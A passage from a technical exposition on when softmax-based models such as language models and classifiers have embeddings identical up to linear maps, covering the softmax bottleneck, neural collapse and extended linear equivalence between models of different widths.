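If $f=Af'$ and all embeddings in both models have length 1, then $A$ must preserve the length of every embedding, so the matrix $B$ in the earlier example couldn't relate two such models. Each input gives one linear equation for the $m(m+1)/2$ distinct entries of $A^\top A$. With enough sufficiently varied inputs (295,296 if $m=768$), $A^\top A$ must be the identity matrix, so $A$ is a rotation or reflection. Two models can differ by a rotation and still give identical outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) proves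 this for models with RMS normalisation by rotating the hidden vectors and adjusting the weights to match.

Normalisation layers usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which has to count as part of $g$ for the embeddings to lie on a sphere. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so the normalised coordinates sum to zero. These vectors therefore span at most $m-1$ dimensions and fail the diversity condition. The learned offset that follows acts as an output bias, so a constant coordinate can replace the lost dimension.

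The theorem as stated does not cover models that cap their logits. Google's Gemma 2, for example, replaces each logit $z$ with $c\tanh(z/c)$, which stays between $-c$ and $c$. If two such models give the same probabilities for an input, their capped logits still differ by the same amount for every output, but undoing the cap turns that shared shift into a different change for each output.

One counterexample has $m=1$, $c=30$ and two outputs, with unembeddings 1 and 0 in the first model and 1 and −1 in the second. For the probabilities to match, an embedding of 5 in the second model must correspond to 10.3 in the first, and 10 to 22.9. A linear map that sends 5 to 10.3 would send 10 to 20.6. A large vocabulary leaves much less room for such distortions, and if the common shift is zero, the linear result holds again. There seems to be no published theorem for capped language models.

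Sigmoid losses score each pair separately, giving a probability of $1/(1+e^{-f(x)\cdot g(y)})$ that $x$ and $y$ match. Roeder and colleagues exclude word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors, because it applies a nonlinearity to the score. In the common version of word2vec, that nonlinearity is this sigmoid, and the exclusion is unnecessary if $f$ and $g$ each span the space. A sigmoid is invertible, so equal probabilities imply equal inner products, and the rest of the proof then holds.

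The result is slightly stronger, because the unembeddings match without a shift. Adding $(5,5)$ to all of them would now change the probabilities. Some sigmoid losses add one learned bias to every score. This bias cancels when you subtract a reference output's score, so the usual theorem applies again. The optimum still depends on the negatives, and now also on how many there are.

Different tokenizers are a more serious obstacle, because the two models then predict over different sets of tokens. Marconato and colleagues hypothesise that a version of the theorem might hold for the tokens that the two vocabularies share, under suitable conditions on the probabilities.

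Those conditions could be hard to meet. Suppose that after some text, "unhappy" follows 3% of the time and other words beginning with "un" follow 1% of the time. The true probability of the token "un" is then 1% if the tokenizer treats "unhappy" as one token, but 4% if it splits the word after "un". Two perfect models with different tokenizers would assign different probabilities to a token they share. The proof needs equal log ratios for only $m+1$ tokens, so the result could still hold if the vocabularies share enough tokens that both use in the same way.

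### Generative models outside the form

Some diffusion models have the required form. A discrete diffusion model for text restores a corrupted passage. If it applies a softmax over the vocabulary at each position, it works like BERT, with the noise level as part of $x$. *What Does a Discrete Diffusion Model Learn?* (2026) compares the predictions of independently trained models. Some predict the original token from the whole corrupted passage, and others from every position except the token's own. When all the predictions are converted to the first kind, each pair of models agrees to within 0.05 nats per token on a measure related to KL divergence. This is evidence that the models make similar predictions, as the theorem requires, but the comparison does not cover their embeddings.

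Image diffusion models output pixel values instead of probabilities. *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026) examines models in which a transformer receives a noisy image and its final linear layer predicts the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. No published identifiability theorem seems to cover the last hidden layer of such a model.

The same algebra still gives a partial answer. Let $h(x)$ be the last hidden vector for one patch of the image, and $W$ the final weight matrix, with any bias absorbed as before. Two perfectly trained models predict the same averages, so $Wh(x)=W'h'(x)$. If $W$ has rank $m$, then $h$ is a linear function of $h'$. But a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours has only 768 values, so the rank of $W$ is at most 768. If $m$ is 1,024, at least 256 directions of $h$ have no effect on the output, and two perfectly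 trained models can differ in those directions.

*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) gives a stronger guarantee for a different quantity. It shows how to encode an image as noise by following a deterministic equation. For a given noising process, the data distribution completely determines this encoding if there is enough data, model capacity and accurate optimisation. Two separately trained models then give an image exactly the same encoding, rather than encodings that match only up to a linear map. But the encoding has as many numbers as the image, and it is not a hidden layer of the network.

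*Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) trains a contrastive encoder on the features of a frozen diffusion model. The guarantee applies to the encoder rather than to the diffusion model, and it assumes that the diffusion features preserve all the information about the hidden state.

Autoencoders compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct it. Without further restrictions, the code is not identifiable up to linear maps. For example, the encoder could cube every number in the code and the decoder could take cube roots, leaving the reconstruction unchanged. A masked autoencoder reconstructs an image from part of it. Its best output is unique and equals the average of the images consistent with the visible part. Nelson and colleagues use this uniqueness to prove that the codes of separately trained models approximately agree up to rotations, reflections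 and shifts if the decoder nearly preserves distances.

Generators that start from random latent variables have a similar problem. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) explains that rotating the latent variables can leave their distribution unchanged, so a generator that undoes the rotation produces the same data. That rotation is linear, but rotating each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin is not, and it also leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged. Two generators can therefore produce exactly the same distribution of images while no linear map relates their latent variables.

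## Too few labels, unused directions and the softmax bottleneck

A model can have the right softmax form and still fail the diversity condition, which requires the embeddings and the shifted unembeddings each to span all $m$ dimensions. For example, an image classifier with $m=3$ and only three labels fails it. The reference label's shifted unembedding is always zero, and the other two span at most a plane, so only the part of $f(x)$ in that plane affects the probabilities. In the remaining direction, the network can store anything, such as the brightness of the image. A second network with identical predictions can store something else there, so there may be no linear map between the two networks' embeddings.

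With $k$ labels, at most $k-1$ shifted unembeddings are nonzero, so filling $m$ dimensions takes $k\ge m+1$ labels, as Roeder and colleagues state.

| Model | $m$ | $k$ | Dimensions the predictions constrain | Dimensions left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-class image classifier | 512 | 10 | at most 9 | at least 503 |
| Thousand-class image classifier | 2,048 | 1,000 | at most 999 | at least 1,049 |
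| Smallest GPT-2 | 768 | about 50,000 | up to 768 | possibly none |

The first two widths are those of the image networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Researchers often reuse their last hidden layer for other tasks. Suppose a linear probe on a ten-class ResNet-18 detects whether a photograph was taken outdoors. If the probe uses the 503 free dimensions, it may have no counterpart in another network with the same predictions. The part of the representation that affects the probabilities must still match between the two networks up to a linear map, which is the idea behind extended linear equivalence.

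### Does training keep the vectors independent?

Having enough labels doesn't guarantee that their vectors are linearly independent. Roeder and colleagues call independence a mild assumption for neural networks because the initial weights are random, and $m$ random vectors in $m$ dimensions are dependent with probability zero. For example, two random arrows in a plane almost never lie along the same line.

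This is right for a table of unembeddings at the start of training, but it can fail for the embeddings. Suppose a ReLU neuron in the last hidden layer starts with negative incoming weights and a negative bias, and the layer below outputs only non-negative numbers. The neuron then outputs zero for every input, so the embeddings miss a dimension. This has a small but positive probability, and gradient descent can't fix it because no gradient reaches the neuron's weights.

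Training can also bring independent vectors ever closer to dependence, though a finite number of gradient steps is unlikely to make them exactly dependent. The best-known example is *neural collapse*, which appears late in the training of classifiers. As *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes it, the embeddings of each class converge to their mean. The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and equally spread out, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. Each class's unembedding lines up with its class mean.

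With ten classes, this shape has nine dimensions. Embeddings that filled all 512 dimensions before collapse end up in at most ten, one of which comes from their overall average. Having too few labels already violates the diversity condition for the unembeddings, and collapse violates it for the embeddings too.

Two fully collapsed classifiers match more closely than the theorem guarantees. Their class means form the same shape, so a rotation or reflection, a rescaling and a shift will align them. This match comes from the geometry that training favours, since equal predictions alone would not force it. It also involves very little information, because a fully collapsed embedding encodes only the class.

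The perfect shape requires $k\le m+1$ and diversity requires $k\ge m+1$, so both can hold only when $k=m+1$. In that case, the collapsed vectors span the space. Collapse in its original form also requires equally common classes and labels without noise. Text has neither, since some tokens are far more common than others and the same context can precede different tokens.

*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and Zhu, 2023) finds that when a model has many more classes than dimensions, training instead maximises the smallest margin between any one class and all the rest. The paper proves this for embeddings confined to a sphere, under conditions on $k$ and $m$. This tendency should favour diversity, because vectors lying in a hyperplane would leave unused a direction that could help to separate them.

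In language models, near-dependence is a more realistic worry than exact dependence. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Gao and colleagues that unembeddings tend to cluster in a narrow cone. Clustering around one common vector is harmless in itself, because shifting the unembeddings subtracts that vector. But if the remaining differences are tiny in some directions, every choice of $L$ in the proof is nearly singular.

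### The softmax bottleneck

A large vocabulary makes diversity easy to satisfy, but it can also leave the model unable to express the true distribution. To see why, return to the table of log ratios, with its row for each context and column for each token. It is a product of two matrices:

$$R=F\,\tilde G^\top$$

The rows of $F$ are the embeddings and the rows of $\tilde G$ are the shifted unembeddings. Both matrices have $m$ columns, so $R$ has rank at most $m$, however powerful the layers below are. Let $r$ be the rank of the same table for the true distribution. A model needs width at least $r$ to give the true probabilities, and width $r$ is enough because factoring the true table gives suitable embeddings and shifted unembeddings.

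*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) identified this limit, the *softmax bottleneck*, in the recurrent language models of the time. The paper uses log-probabilities, which equal the log ratios plus a constant for each row. These constants can raise the rank by at most one, so a model's table of log-probabilities has rank at most $m+1$. For the smallest GPT-2 the limit is 769, while a table with about 50,000 columns could in principle have rank 50,000.

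Call a model exact if it gives the true probabilities. A model can be both exact and diverse only when $m=r$, because an exact model's table has rank $r$ and a diverse model's table has rank exactly $m$. If $m<r$, the bottleneck prevents any model from being exact, and if $m>r$, exact models exist but none of them is diverse. Developers choose $m$ to suit their budget and hardware, without knowing $r$.

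Yang and colleagues conjectured that $r$ is very large for natural language. For example, "north" often precedes "Korea" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history, and they expected countless such dependencies to be hard to compress into a few hundred dimensions. Their main evidence was a model that averages several softmax distributions. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, it reduced perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. This evidence is indirect, because the averaging could help for reasons other than rank. The identifiability theorem also doesn't cover a model that avoids the bottleneck this way, because the logarithm of an average of softmaxes is not an inner product.

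### How many dimensions does text need?

The rank limit applies only if the model must give every token its exact probability. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision, for any vocabulary size. The rank argument also requires every true probability to be positive, as Yang and colleagues assume, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. A softmax never outputs exactly zero but can approach it as the logits grow, and fewer dimensions may be enough in that limit.

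The number of dimensions $m$ that a softmax model needs depends on how many continuations are plausible. Suppose that after each context exactly $k'$ tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) proves that, if the vocabulary has more than $m$ tokens and at least $2k'+2$, a softmax model can approach every such distribution if and only if $m\ge 2k'$.

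A small case shows why $2k'$ dimensions are enough. Suppose six tokens are numbered 1 to 6, $k'=2$ and $m=4$, and token $t$ has the unembedding $(t,t^2,t^3,t^4)$. The logits are then the values of a polynomial in $t$, and the embedding holds its coefficients. To select tokens 2 and 4, we want a polynomial that is highest at those two points, such as $-(t-2)^2(t-4)^2$. Expanding it gives the embedding $(96,-52,12,-1)$ and a constant, which doesn't affect the softmax. With the constant included, the logits of the six tokens are −9, 0, −1, 0, −9 and −64. Multiplying the embedding by 10 gives tokens 2 and 4 a probability of almost exactly one half each. Each plausible token adds a squared factor, which raises the polynomial's degree by two and so takes two more dimensions.

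Three dimensions would not be enough. By Radon's theorem, you can split any five unembeddings in three-dimensional space into two groups so that some weighted average of one group equals some weighted average of the other. The smaller group has at most two tokens. Logits are linear in the unembeddings, so for any embedding the same weighted averages of the two groups' logits are also equal. So no embedding can give every token in the smaller group a higher logit than every token in the larger one, but some pair of plausible tokens requires this.

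For the smallest GPT-2, the limit is 384 equally likely tokens. Far more than 384 tokens are plausible after "My name is". But a model of real text doesn't need to represent every possible set of 384 tokens, so the theorem doesn't establish that 768 dimensions are too few. The construction requires very precise embeddings. Zucchet and colleagues' guarantee for slightly inaccurate embeddings uses a width proportional to $k'\log(k/k')$.

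They also trained small transformers on synthetic text that reproduces the three-word statistics of a collection of children's stories. Increasing the embedding dimension clearly improved predictions after word pairs with many plausible successors but barely changed them after pairs with only one, which fits the theory. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (2026), Basri and Jacobs conclude that the bottleneck is less of a concern in practice. They prove that even a random table of unembeddings allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens.

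Direct measurements also count against the conjecture that text needs a very high rank. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) took about 84,000 contexts from the training corpus of the Pythia language models and counted which tokens followed each one. Izzo then fitted free embeddings and unembeddings of dimension 2,560 directly to these frequencies, without a network. The fit matched the frequencies far more closely than any trained Pythia model did, including the largest, with 12 billion parameters, so the bottleneck explains little of the models' error on these contexts.

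However, training involves about 300 billion predictions, and adding contexts to the table can raise its rank but not lower it. Izzo leaves open whether the low-rank structure would persist with more contexts. A table that is well approximated at rank 2,560 can also have a much higher exact rank, and the theorem's premise depends on the exact rank.

The logits of trained models show a related pattern. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built tables of logits in which each row is an opening text and each column pairs a continuation with a candidate next token. The width $m$ doesn't cap a table's rank, because each continuation changes the embedding. They found that the $i$-th largest singular value (the size of the $i$-th largest of the rank-one pieces that add up to the table) was roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$.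 The exponent $\alpha$ was slightly above one half for most trained models, including 0.536 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, and about 0.374 for a smaller OLMo before any training.

If the exponent is above one half, some fixed rank achieves any given accuracy however large the table grows, but below one half the necessary rank grows in proportion to the table. Because 0.536 is only just above one half, capturing 90% of the sum of squared singular values would take a rank in the tens of trillions if the pattern continued indefinitely. Training evidently makes the logits more compressible, but this is a long way from showing that a small rank is exact, and the measurements are of models' predictions, not text itself.

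### When no model is exact

If $r$ exceeds $m$, the model is *misspecified*, meaning no setting of its weights gives the true distribution. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, describes training in this case geometrically. With the unembeddings fixed, letting the embedding range over all of $\mathbb{R}^m$ produces a surface of at most $m$ dimensions inside the set of all distributions over the vocabulary. Training adjusts the unembeddings to bring this surface as close as possible to the true distributions, measured by average KL divergence.

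The theorem can still hold when the models are misspecified, because two diverse models that share the same wrong distribution are linearly equivalent. But two different surfaces can be equally close to the truth, as in the earlier example with three labels and one dimension. That example relied on an exact symmetry that real text lacks, so the best fit to real text may well be unique. This seems to be unproven, and even if the best fit is unique, many other fits could be almost as good.

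Impossible tokens cause a separate problem. Roeder and colleagues assume that the candidates for each input are exactly the outputs that can occur, but a language model scores its whole vocabulary. In the toy case, take two contexts after which "cat" and "dog" are equally likely and "the" never follows. One run might give the two contexts the embeddings $(t,t)$ and $(2t,2t)$, and another run might give them $(2t,2t)$ and $(t,t)$, with $t$ growing in both runs during training. A linear map that doubles the first embedding must also double the second, but the second is halved here, so no linear map relates the two runs at any stage of training.

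If the best model of width $m$ is not exact, then after some context it gives some token too low a probability. We can lower the loss by adding one dimension in which only that context's embedding and that token's unembedding are nonzero, and using it to raise that one logit slightly. The best model of width $m+1$ is therefore strictly better than the best model of width $m$, so the two have different probabilities and the theorem does not apply to them.

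Experiments also show that width changes predictions. Godey and Artzi trained eight language models of about 2 billion parameters with the same transformer layers, but restricted the rank of the last linear layer to values from 32 to 4,096. A higher rank gave a consistently lower loss. The rank-4,096 model reached the same loss after 700 million tokens as the rank-32 model did after 11 billion.

They attribute much of this gap to training rather than to what the models can express. The gradient passes back through the last layer, and in the trained models they examined, it lost 95–99% of its size there. To separate the two explanations, they invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Two dimensions are enough to express this language to any precision, but with 131,072 symbols, a transformer with 576 dimensions failed to learn it properly at any learning rate they tried.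 So two training runs may not reach a good optimum even when the model can express one.

Models of the same width also differ. Izzo compared Pythia models of equal size trained on the same corpus, but with different random starts and data orders. At 70 million parameters, two runs differed more from each other, on average, than from the frequencies in the training text. For the two larger sizes tested, the runs were closer to each other than to the text. Larger models seem to learn a more stable shared distribution, but no two runs in these comparisons produced the equal probabilities that the theorem assumes.

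## Models of different width: agreement on a subspace

The theorem so far compares two models of the same width $m$, at least one of which is diverse. It can't relate the four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, because their widths range from 768 to 1,600 and no invertible matrix can relate vectors of different lengths. *All or None* (Marconato et al., AISTATS 2025) drops the requirements of equal width and diversity. It proves that two models of any widths give the same probabilities exactly when invertible linear maps relate the parts of their vectors that affect the probabilities.

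### The parts that affect the probabilities

Let $\mathcal F$ be the span of a model's embeddings and $\mathcal G$ the span of its shifted unembeddings. In a diverse model both equal $\mathbb{R}^m$, but here either can be smaller.

The *orthogonal projector* $P_{\mathcal F}$ is the matrix that sends every vector to the nearest point of $\mathcal F$, like a shadow falling straight down onto a floor. It leaves vectors in $\mathcal F$ unchanged. It is also symmetric, so it can move from one side of an inner product to the other. Every embedding lies in $\mathcal F$ and every shifted unembedding lies in $\mathcal G$, so

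$$f(x)\cdot\tilde g(y)=\big(P_{\mathcal F}f(x)\big)\cdot\big(P_{\mathcal G}\,\tilde g(y)\big)=f(x)\cdot P_{\mathcal F}P_{\mathcal G}\,\tilde g(y).$$

Marconato and colleagues use the product $P_{\mathcal F}P_{\mathcal G}$ to define two subspaces:

$$\mathcal M=\operatorname{Im}(P_{\mathcal F}P_{\mathcal G}),\qquad \mathcal N=\ker(P_{\mathcal F}P_{\mathcal G})^{\perp}.$$

The image (Im) of a matrix is the set of its possible outputs, the kernel (ker) is the set of vectors it sends to zero, and $\perp$ means all vectors perpendicular to a set. In terms of shadows, $\mathcal M$ is the shadow of $\mathcal G$ on $\mathcal F$, and $\mathcal N$ is the shadow of $\mathcal F$ on $\mathcal G$. The two have the same dimension, and they contain everything that matters for the logits:

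$$f(x)\cdot\tilde g(y)=\big(P_{\mathcal M}f(x)\big)\cdot\big(P_{\mathcal N}\,\tilde g(y)\big).$$

To see why, let $u=f(x)-P_{\mathcal M}f(x)$ be the part of an embedding that $P_{\mathcal M}$ removes. It lies in $\mathcal F$, so $u\cdot w=u\cdot P_{\mathcal F}w$ for any $w$ in $\mathcal G$. Since $P_{\mathcal F}w$ lies in $\mathcal M$ and $u$ is perpendicular to $\mathcal M$, $u\cdot w=0$. The removed part therefore has no effect on any log ratio. The same argument works for the unembeddings with the roles swapped.

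### An example in three dimensions

Suppose $m=3$, the embeddings span directions 1 and 2, and the shifted unembeddings span directions 1 and 3. Then

$$P_{\mathcal F}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad P_{\mathcal G}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P_{\mathcal F}P_{\mathcal G}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both $\mathcal M$ and $\mathcal N$ are the line along direction 1. (Marconato and colleagues use the same example, but their formula for $P_{\mathcal G}$ mistakenly has direction 2 in place of direction 1.)

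Here is a model of this kind, next to a model of width 1:

| | Width 3 | Width 1 |
|---|---|---|
| embedding of $x_1$ | $(1,5,0)$ | $1$ |
| embedding of $x_2$ | $(2,-3,0)$ | $2$ |
| embedding of $x_3$ | $(3,2,0)$ | $3$ |
| unembedding of "the" | $(0,0,0)$ | $0$ |
| unembedding of "cat" | $(1,0,4)$ | $1$ |
| unembedding of "dog" | $(-1,0,2)$ | $-1$ |

In the three contexts, both models give "cat" the logits 1, 2 and 3 and "dog" the logits −1, −2 and −3. They give "the" a logit of 0 in every context. Their predictions are therefore identical, although one model stores three times as many numbers per vector.

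The second coordinate of the wide model's embeddings can take any value without changing any logit. Squaring it, for example, changes the embeddings to $(1,25,0)$, $(2,9,0)$ and $(3,4,0)$. No linear map does this, because the original embedding of $x_3$ is the sum of the other two, so a linear map that produced the first two new embeddings would send the third to $(3,34,0)$.

The third coordinate also lies outside $\mathcal M$, but the embeddings can't vary freely along it because the unembeddings already use it. For example, changing the embedding of $x_1$ to $(1,5,2)$ would raise the logit of "cat" from 1 to 9. An embedding can vary freely only in directions perpendicular to every shifted unembedding.

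Marconato and colleagues give a two-dimensional example of such a distortion. Their three unembeddings, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, span the plane, but the differences between them span only the vertical direction. Adding a wavy function to the first coordinate of the embeddings shifts all three logits by the same amount, so the softmax output stays the same.

In the three-dimensional example, $\mathcal M$ is the intersection of $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$. This happens when the two projectors commute, which in general they do not. For example, with $m=2$, the embeddings could be $(t,t)$, on the diagonal, and the shifted unembeddings $(s,0)$, on the horizontal axis. The two lines meet only at zero, but the inner product is $ts$, so the predictions still depend on the input. Here $\mathcal M$ is the diagonal and $\mathcal N$ is the horizontal axis, which is why the definition needs two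 subspaces.

### Effective complexity

Marconato and colleagues call the dimension of $\mathcal M$ the model's *effective complexity*. It equals

$$\dim\mathcal M=\dim\mathcal F-\dim(\mathcal F\cap\mathcal G^{\perp}),$$

the number of dimensions that the embeddings fill, minus the number of those that no shifted unembedding can detect. In the three-dimensional example this is $2-1=1$. Effective complexity can't exceed $m$ or $k-1$.

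Effective complexity is also the rank of the table of log ratios from the discussion of the softmax bottleneck, so it depends only on the predictions. In principle, an outsider could compute it without seeing the network. Golowich and colleagues cite earlier work that used the low rank of next-token logits to learn about models behind commercial interfaces.

Effective complexity is an exact rank, though, so a tiny change in the embeddings can alter it. A direction that changes every logit by less than a millionth counts as much as one that determines whether the model predicts "cat" or "dog". In the three-dimensional example, adding 0.000001 to the third coordinate of one embedding would raise the effective complexity from 1 to 2 while barely changing the predictions.

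### The theorem

Let a second model have width $m'$, which may differ from $m$, and subspaces $\mathcal M'$ and $\mathcal N'$. The two models are *extended-linearly equivalent* if $\mathcal M$ and $\mathcal M'$ have the same dimension and there are two $m\times m'$ matrices $A$ and $C$ such that, for all $x$ and $y$,

$$P_{\mathcal M}f(x)=A\,P_{\mathcal M'}f'(x),\qquad P_{\mathcal N}\,\tilde g(y)=C\,P_{\mathcal N'}\,\tilde g'(y),\qquad A^\top C=P_{\mathcal M'}P_{\mathcal N'}.$$

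The matrix $A$ must map $\mathcal M'$ invertibly onto $\mathcal M$ and send everything perpendicular to $\mathcal M'$ to zero, and $C$ must do the same for $\mathcal N'$ and $\mathcal N$. The third equation replaces the inverse transpose in the original theorem and ensures that the two maps together preserve inner products.

The theorem states that two models of any widths have the same output distribution if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent.

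One direction is a substitution. If the models are equivalent, then

$$f(x)\cdot\tilde g(y)=\big(P_{\mathcal M'}f'(x)\big)\cdot A^\top C\,\big(P_{\mathcal N'}\,\tilde g'(y)\big)=f'(x)\cdot\tilde g'(y),$$

so all log ratios agree. Probabilities sum to 1, so they agree too.

For the other direction, the log ratios of every token's probability to the reference token's, at a fixed input $x$, form a list that is a linear function of $P_{\mathcal M}f(x)$. Different points of $\mathcal M$ give different lists, because no nonzero vector in $\mathcal M$ is perpendicular to all of $\mathcal G$. A linear map can therefore recover $P_{\mathcal M}f(x)$ from the list. A second model with the same probabilities has the same lists, so $A$ is the composition of two invertible linear maps, one from $P_{\mathcal M'}f'(x)$ to the list and one from the list to $P_{\mathcal M}f(x)$. Listing one token's log ratios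 across all inputs gives $C$ in the same way. Marconato and colleagues write out these steps with pseudo-inverses, which extend inverses to matrices that don't have one.

They also check that extended linear equivalence is an equivalence relation, so it sorts models of every width into non-overlapping classes. Each distribution that an inner-product softmax can express then corresponds to exactly one class.

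You can find the shared part using only the weights of the last layer. Projecting an embedding onto $\mathcal G$ keeps everything that affects the logits, and if two models give equal probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their projected embeddings. For example, suppose a ResNet-18 and the wider ResNet-50 give the same probabilities for ten classes. Projection reduces each embedding to at most nine independent numbers, and those match up to a linear map, but the equal probabilities imply nothing about the rest of the embeddings.

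### The original theorem as a special case

Suppose the first model is diverse and both models have width $m$. Then $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ are the whole space, the projectors equal the identity matrix $I$, and $\mathcal M=\mathcal N=\mathbb{R}^m$. The second model must also have effective complexity $m$, so its subspaces are the whole space too. The equations become $f(x)=Af'(x)$ and $\tilde g(y)=C\tilde g'(y)$ with $A^\top C=I$. Therefore $C$ is the inverse transpose of $A$, and the models are linearly equivalent.

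The general theorem covers several other cases:

| First model | Second model with the same probabilities | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| diverse | same width | each embedding is an invertible linear function of the other |
| diverse | wider | the first embedding is a linear function of the second, but the second may contain more |
| diverse | narrower | impossible |
| not diverse | any width | only the projected parts need to match |

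### Comparing a small and a large language model

Suppose a diverse language model of width 768 and a larger model of width 1,600 give exactly the same probabilities. The small model's embedding is then a linear function of the large model's, so a linear probe on the large model can recover anything that a linear probe can recover from the small one. The converse can fail, because the large model's embedding may have up to 832 more dimensions that don't affect the next-token probabilities.

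In this case, the large model can't be diverse, because its effective complexity must equal the small model's, which is 768. Two diverse models of different widths therefore never have the same distribution. Typical small and large models are probably both diverse, since their vocabularies are large. If so, their predictions differ somewhere, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The theorem would apply if both models learned the true distribution exactly, and the wider one would then leave some of its capacity unused. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax bottleneck and impossible tokens, both described earlier, make this difficult, and add that perhaps no finite width is enough.

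The theorem also requires a shared vocabulary, as the original does. This is easiest to arrange within one family of models. For example, *VERS* (2026) uses Qwen3 models of several sizes, which share a tokenizer.

The theorem puts no limit on distortions in the free directions, but Marconato and colleagues argue that these distortions are probably small in trained models. They cite principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Plots of language models' vectors along the first few of these directions often show regular patterns, such as parallel differences between related pairs of words. Large distortions would dominate those directions and hide the patterns. The plots can only rule out large distortions, however, since two or three leading directions reveal little about the hundreds of others. If the distortions are small, the chosen widths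 may happen to make the models diverse, which leaves no room for distortion, or the architecture or training algorithm may favour solutions with little distortion.

Linear maps between models of different sizes work to some extent, although the published tests mostly use hidden layers that the theorem doesn't cover. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between the hidden states of small and large language models. Linear probes and steering vectors (directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its hidden state) still worked well when transferred through these maps. In *VERS*, a steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters shortened the reasoning of every larger model tested, up to 235 billion parameters.

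A second, less successful test in *VERS* used a tool that describes a hidden state in words and then rebuilds the state from the description. The tool was trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the rebuilt states captured 63% of the variance of the originals. When linear maps connected the tool to two larger models, this fell to between 33% and 39%. Sharing one direction is therefore much weaker evidence that models agree than sharing a whole space.

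A fitted map also differs from the matrix $A$ in the theorem. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses regression to fit a map in each direction between two models, and notes that the two maps are not inverses, since no inverse exists when the widths differ. In the theorem, $A$ is invertible between the subspaces $\mathcal M'$ and $\mathcal M$. But finding those subspaces requires the unembeddings, which a regression between hidden states does not use.

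Less theory covers models of different width whose predictions are close but not identical. Nielsen and colleagues show that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee linear agreement even at equal width. Most results in their 2026 paper also assume equal widths, but it includes a first bound on linear similarity that allows different ones. They also trained students of width 2 to 10 to imitate an image classifier of width 10. At every width, students that matched the teacher's logits had high linear similarity to it, while students trained to minimise KL divergence had low similarity. A student of width 2 can have high similarity if its two coordinates are nearly linear functions of the teacher's ten, even though it has lost most of the teacher's representation. Accordingly, linear classifiers recovered the teacher's concepts, such as the colour of a bird's crest, more accurately from the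 wider logit-matching students.

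## Linear features that all equivalent language models share

In many language models, a concept corresponds to a direction. The best-known example is from word vectors of the early 2010s, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Researchers have since found directions in large language models for sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of a place. The general claim that networks represent concepts this way is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 447 papers from 2025 that use the phrase, compared with 11 from 2023.

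The pattern has exceptions. Lee and colleagues note that one set of word vectors, GloVe, solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but under 30% in a larger one. Results also depend on which concept is probed. In a small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello, Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99% in a middle layer. Players alternate, so the colour that counts as "mine" changes with every move, and a single linear probe for colour can't account for the change.

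Marconato and colleagues determine, for several kinds of linear feature, whether a feature found in one trained network is shared by every network with the same predictions. They use the extended linear equivalence from their theorem on models of different width.

### Parallel differences

Their opening example concerns unembeddings. Suppose the difference $g(\text{easiest})-g(\text{easy})$ is parallel to $g(\text{luckiest})-g(\text{lucky})$, so that the first is $\beta$ times the second for some nonzero number $\beta$. Taking the inner product of both with $f(x)$ gives

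$$\log\frac{p(\text{easiest}\mid x)}{p(\text{easy}\mid x)}=\beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{luckiest}\mid x)}{p(\text{lucky}\mid x)}\qquad\text{for all }x.$$

If $\beta=1$ and a context makes "easiest" 20 times as likely as "easy", it also makes "luckiest" 20 times as likely as "lucky". If $\beta=2$ and a context makes "luckiest" 3 times as likely as "lucky", it makes "easiest" 9 times as likely as "easy".

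The equation contains only probabilities, so if one model satisfies it, any model with the same probabilities does too. If the equation holds, the first difference minus $\beta$ times the second is perpendicular to every embedding. When the embeddings span the space, that vector must be zero, so the two differences are parallel. In a diverse model, the predictions therefore determine whether the differences are parallel.

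Without diversity, only the projections of the differences onto $\mathcal N$ have to be parallel. For example, the earlier models with widths 3 and 1 make identical predictions. In the narrow model, the shifted unembeddings of "cat" and "dog" are 1 and −1, which are parallel with $\beta=-1$. In the wide model, they are $(1,0,4)$ and $(-1,0,2)$, which are not parallel, although their projections onto direction 1 are.

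Exact parallelism is a strict requirement because the equation must hold in every context. After "You can thank your", the idiom "thank your lucky stars" makes "lucky" far more likely than "luckiest", but no similar idiom makes "easy" more likely than "easiest". A model that has learned the idiom can therefore have only approximately parallel differences for these two word pairs.

### From a text to the answer to a question

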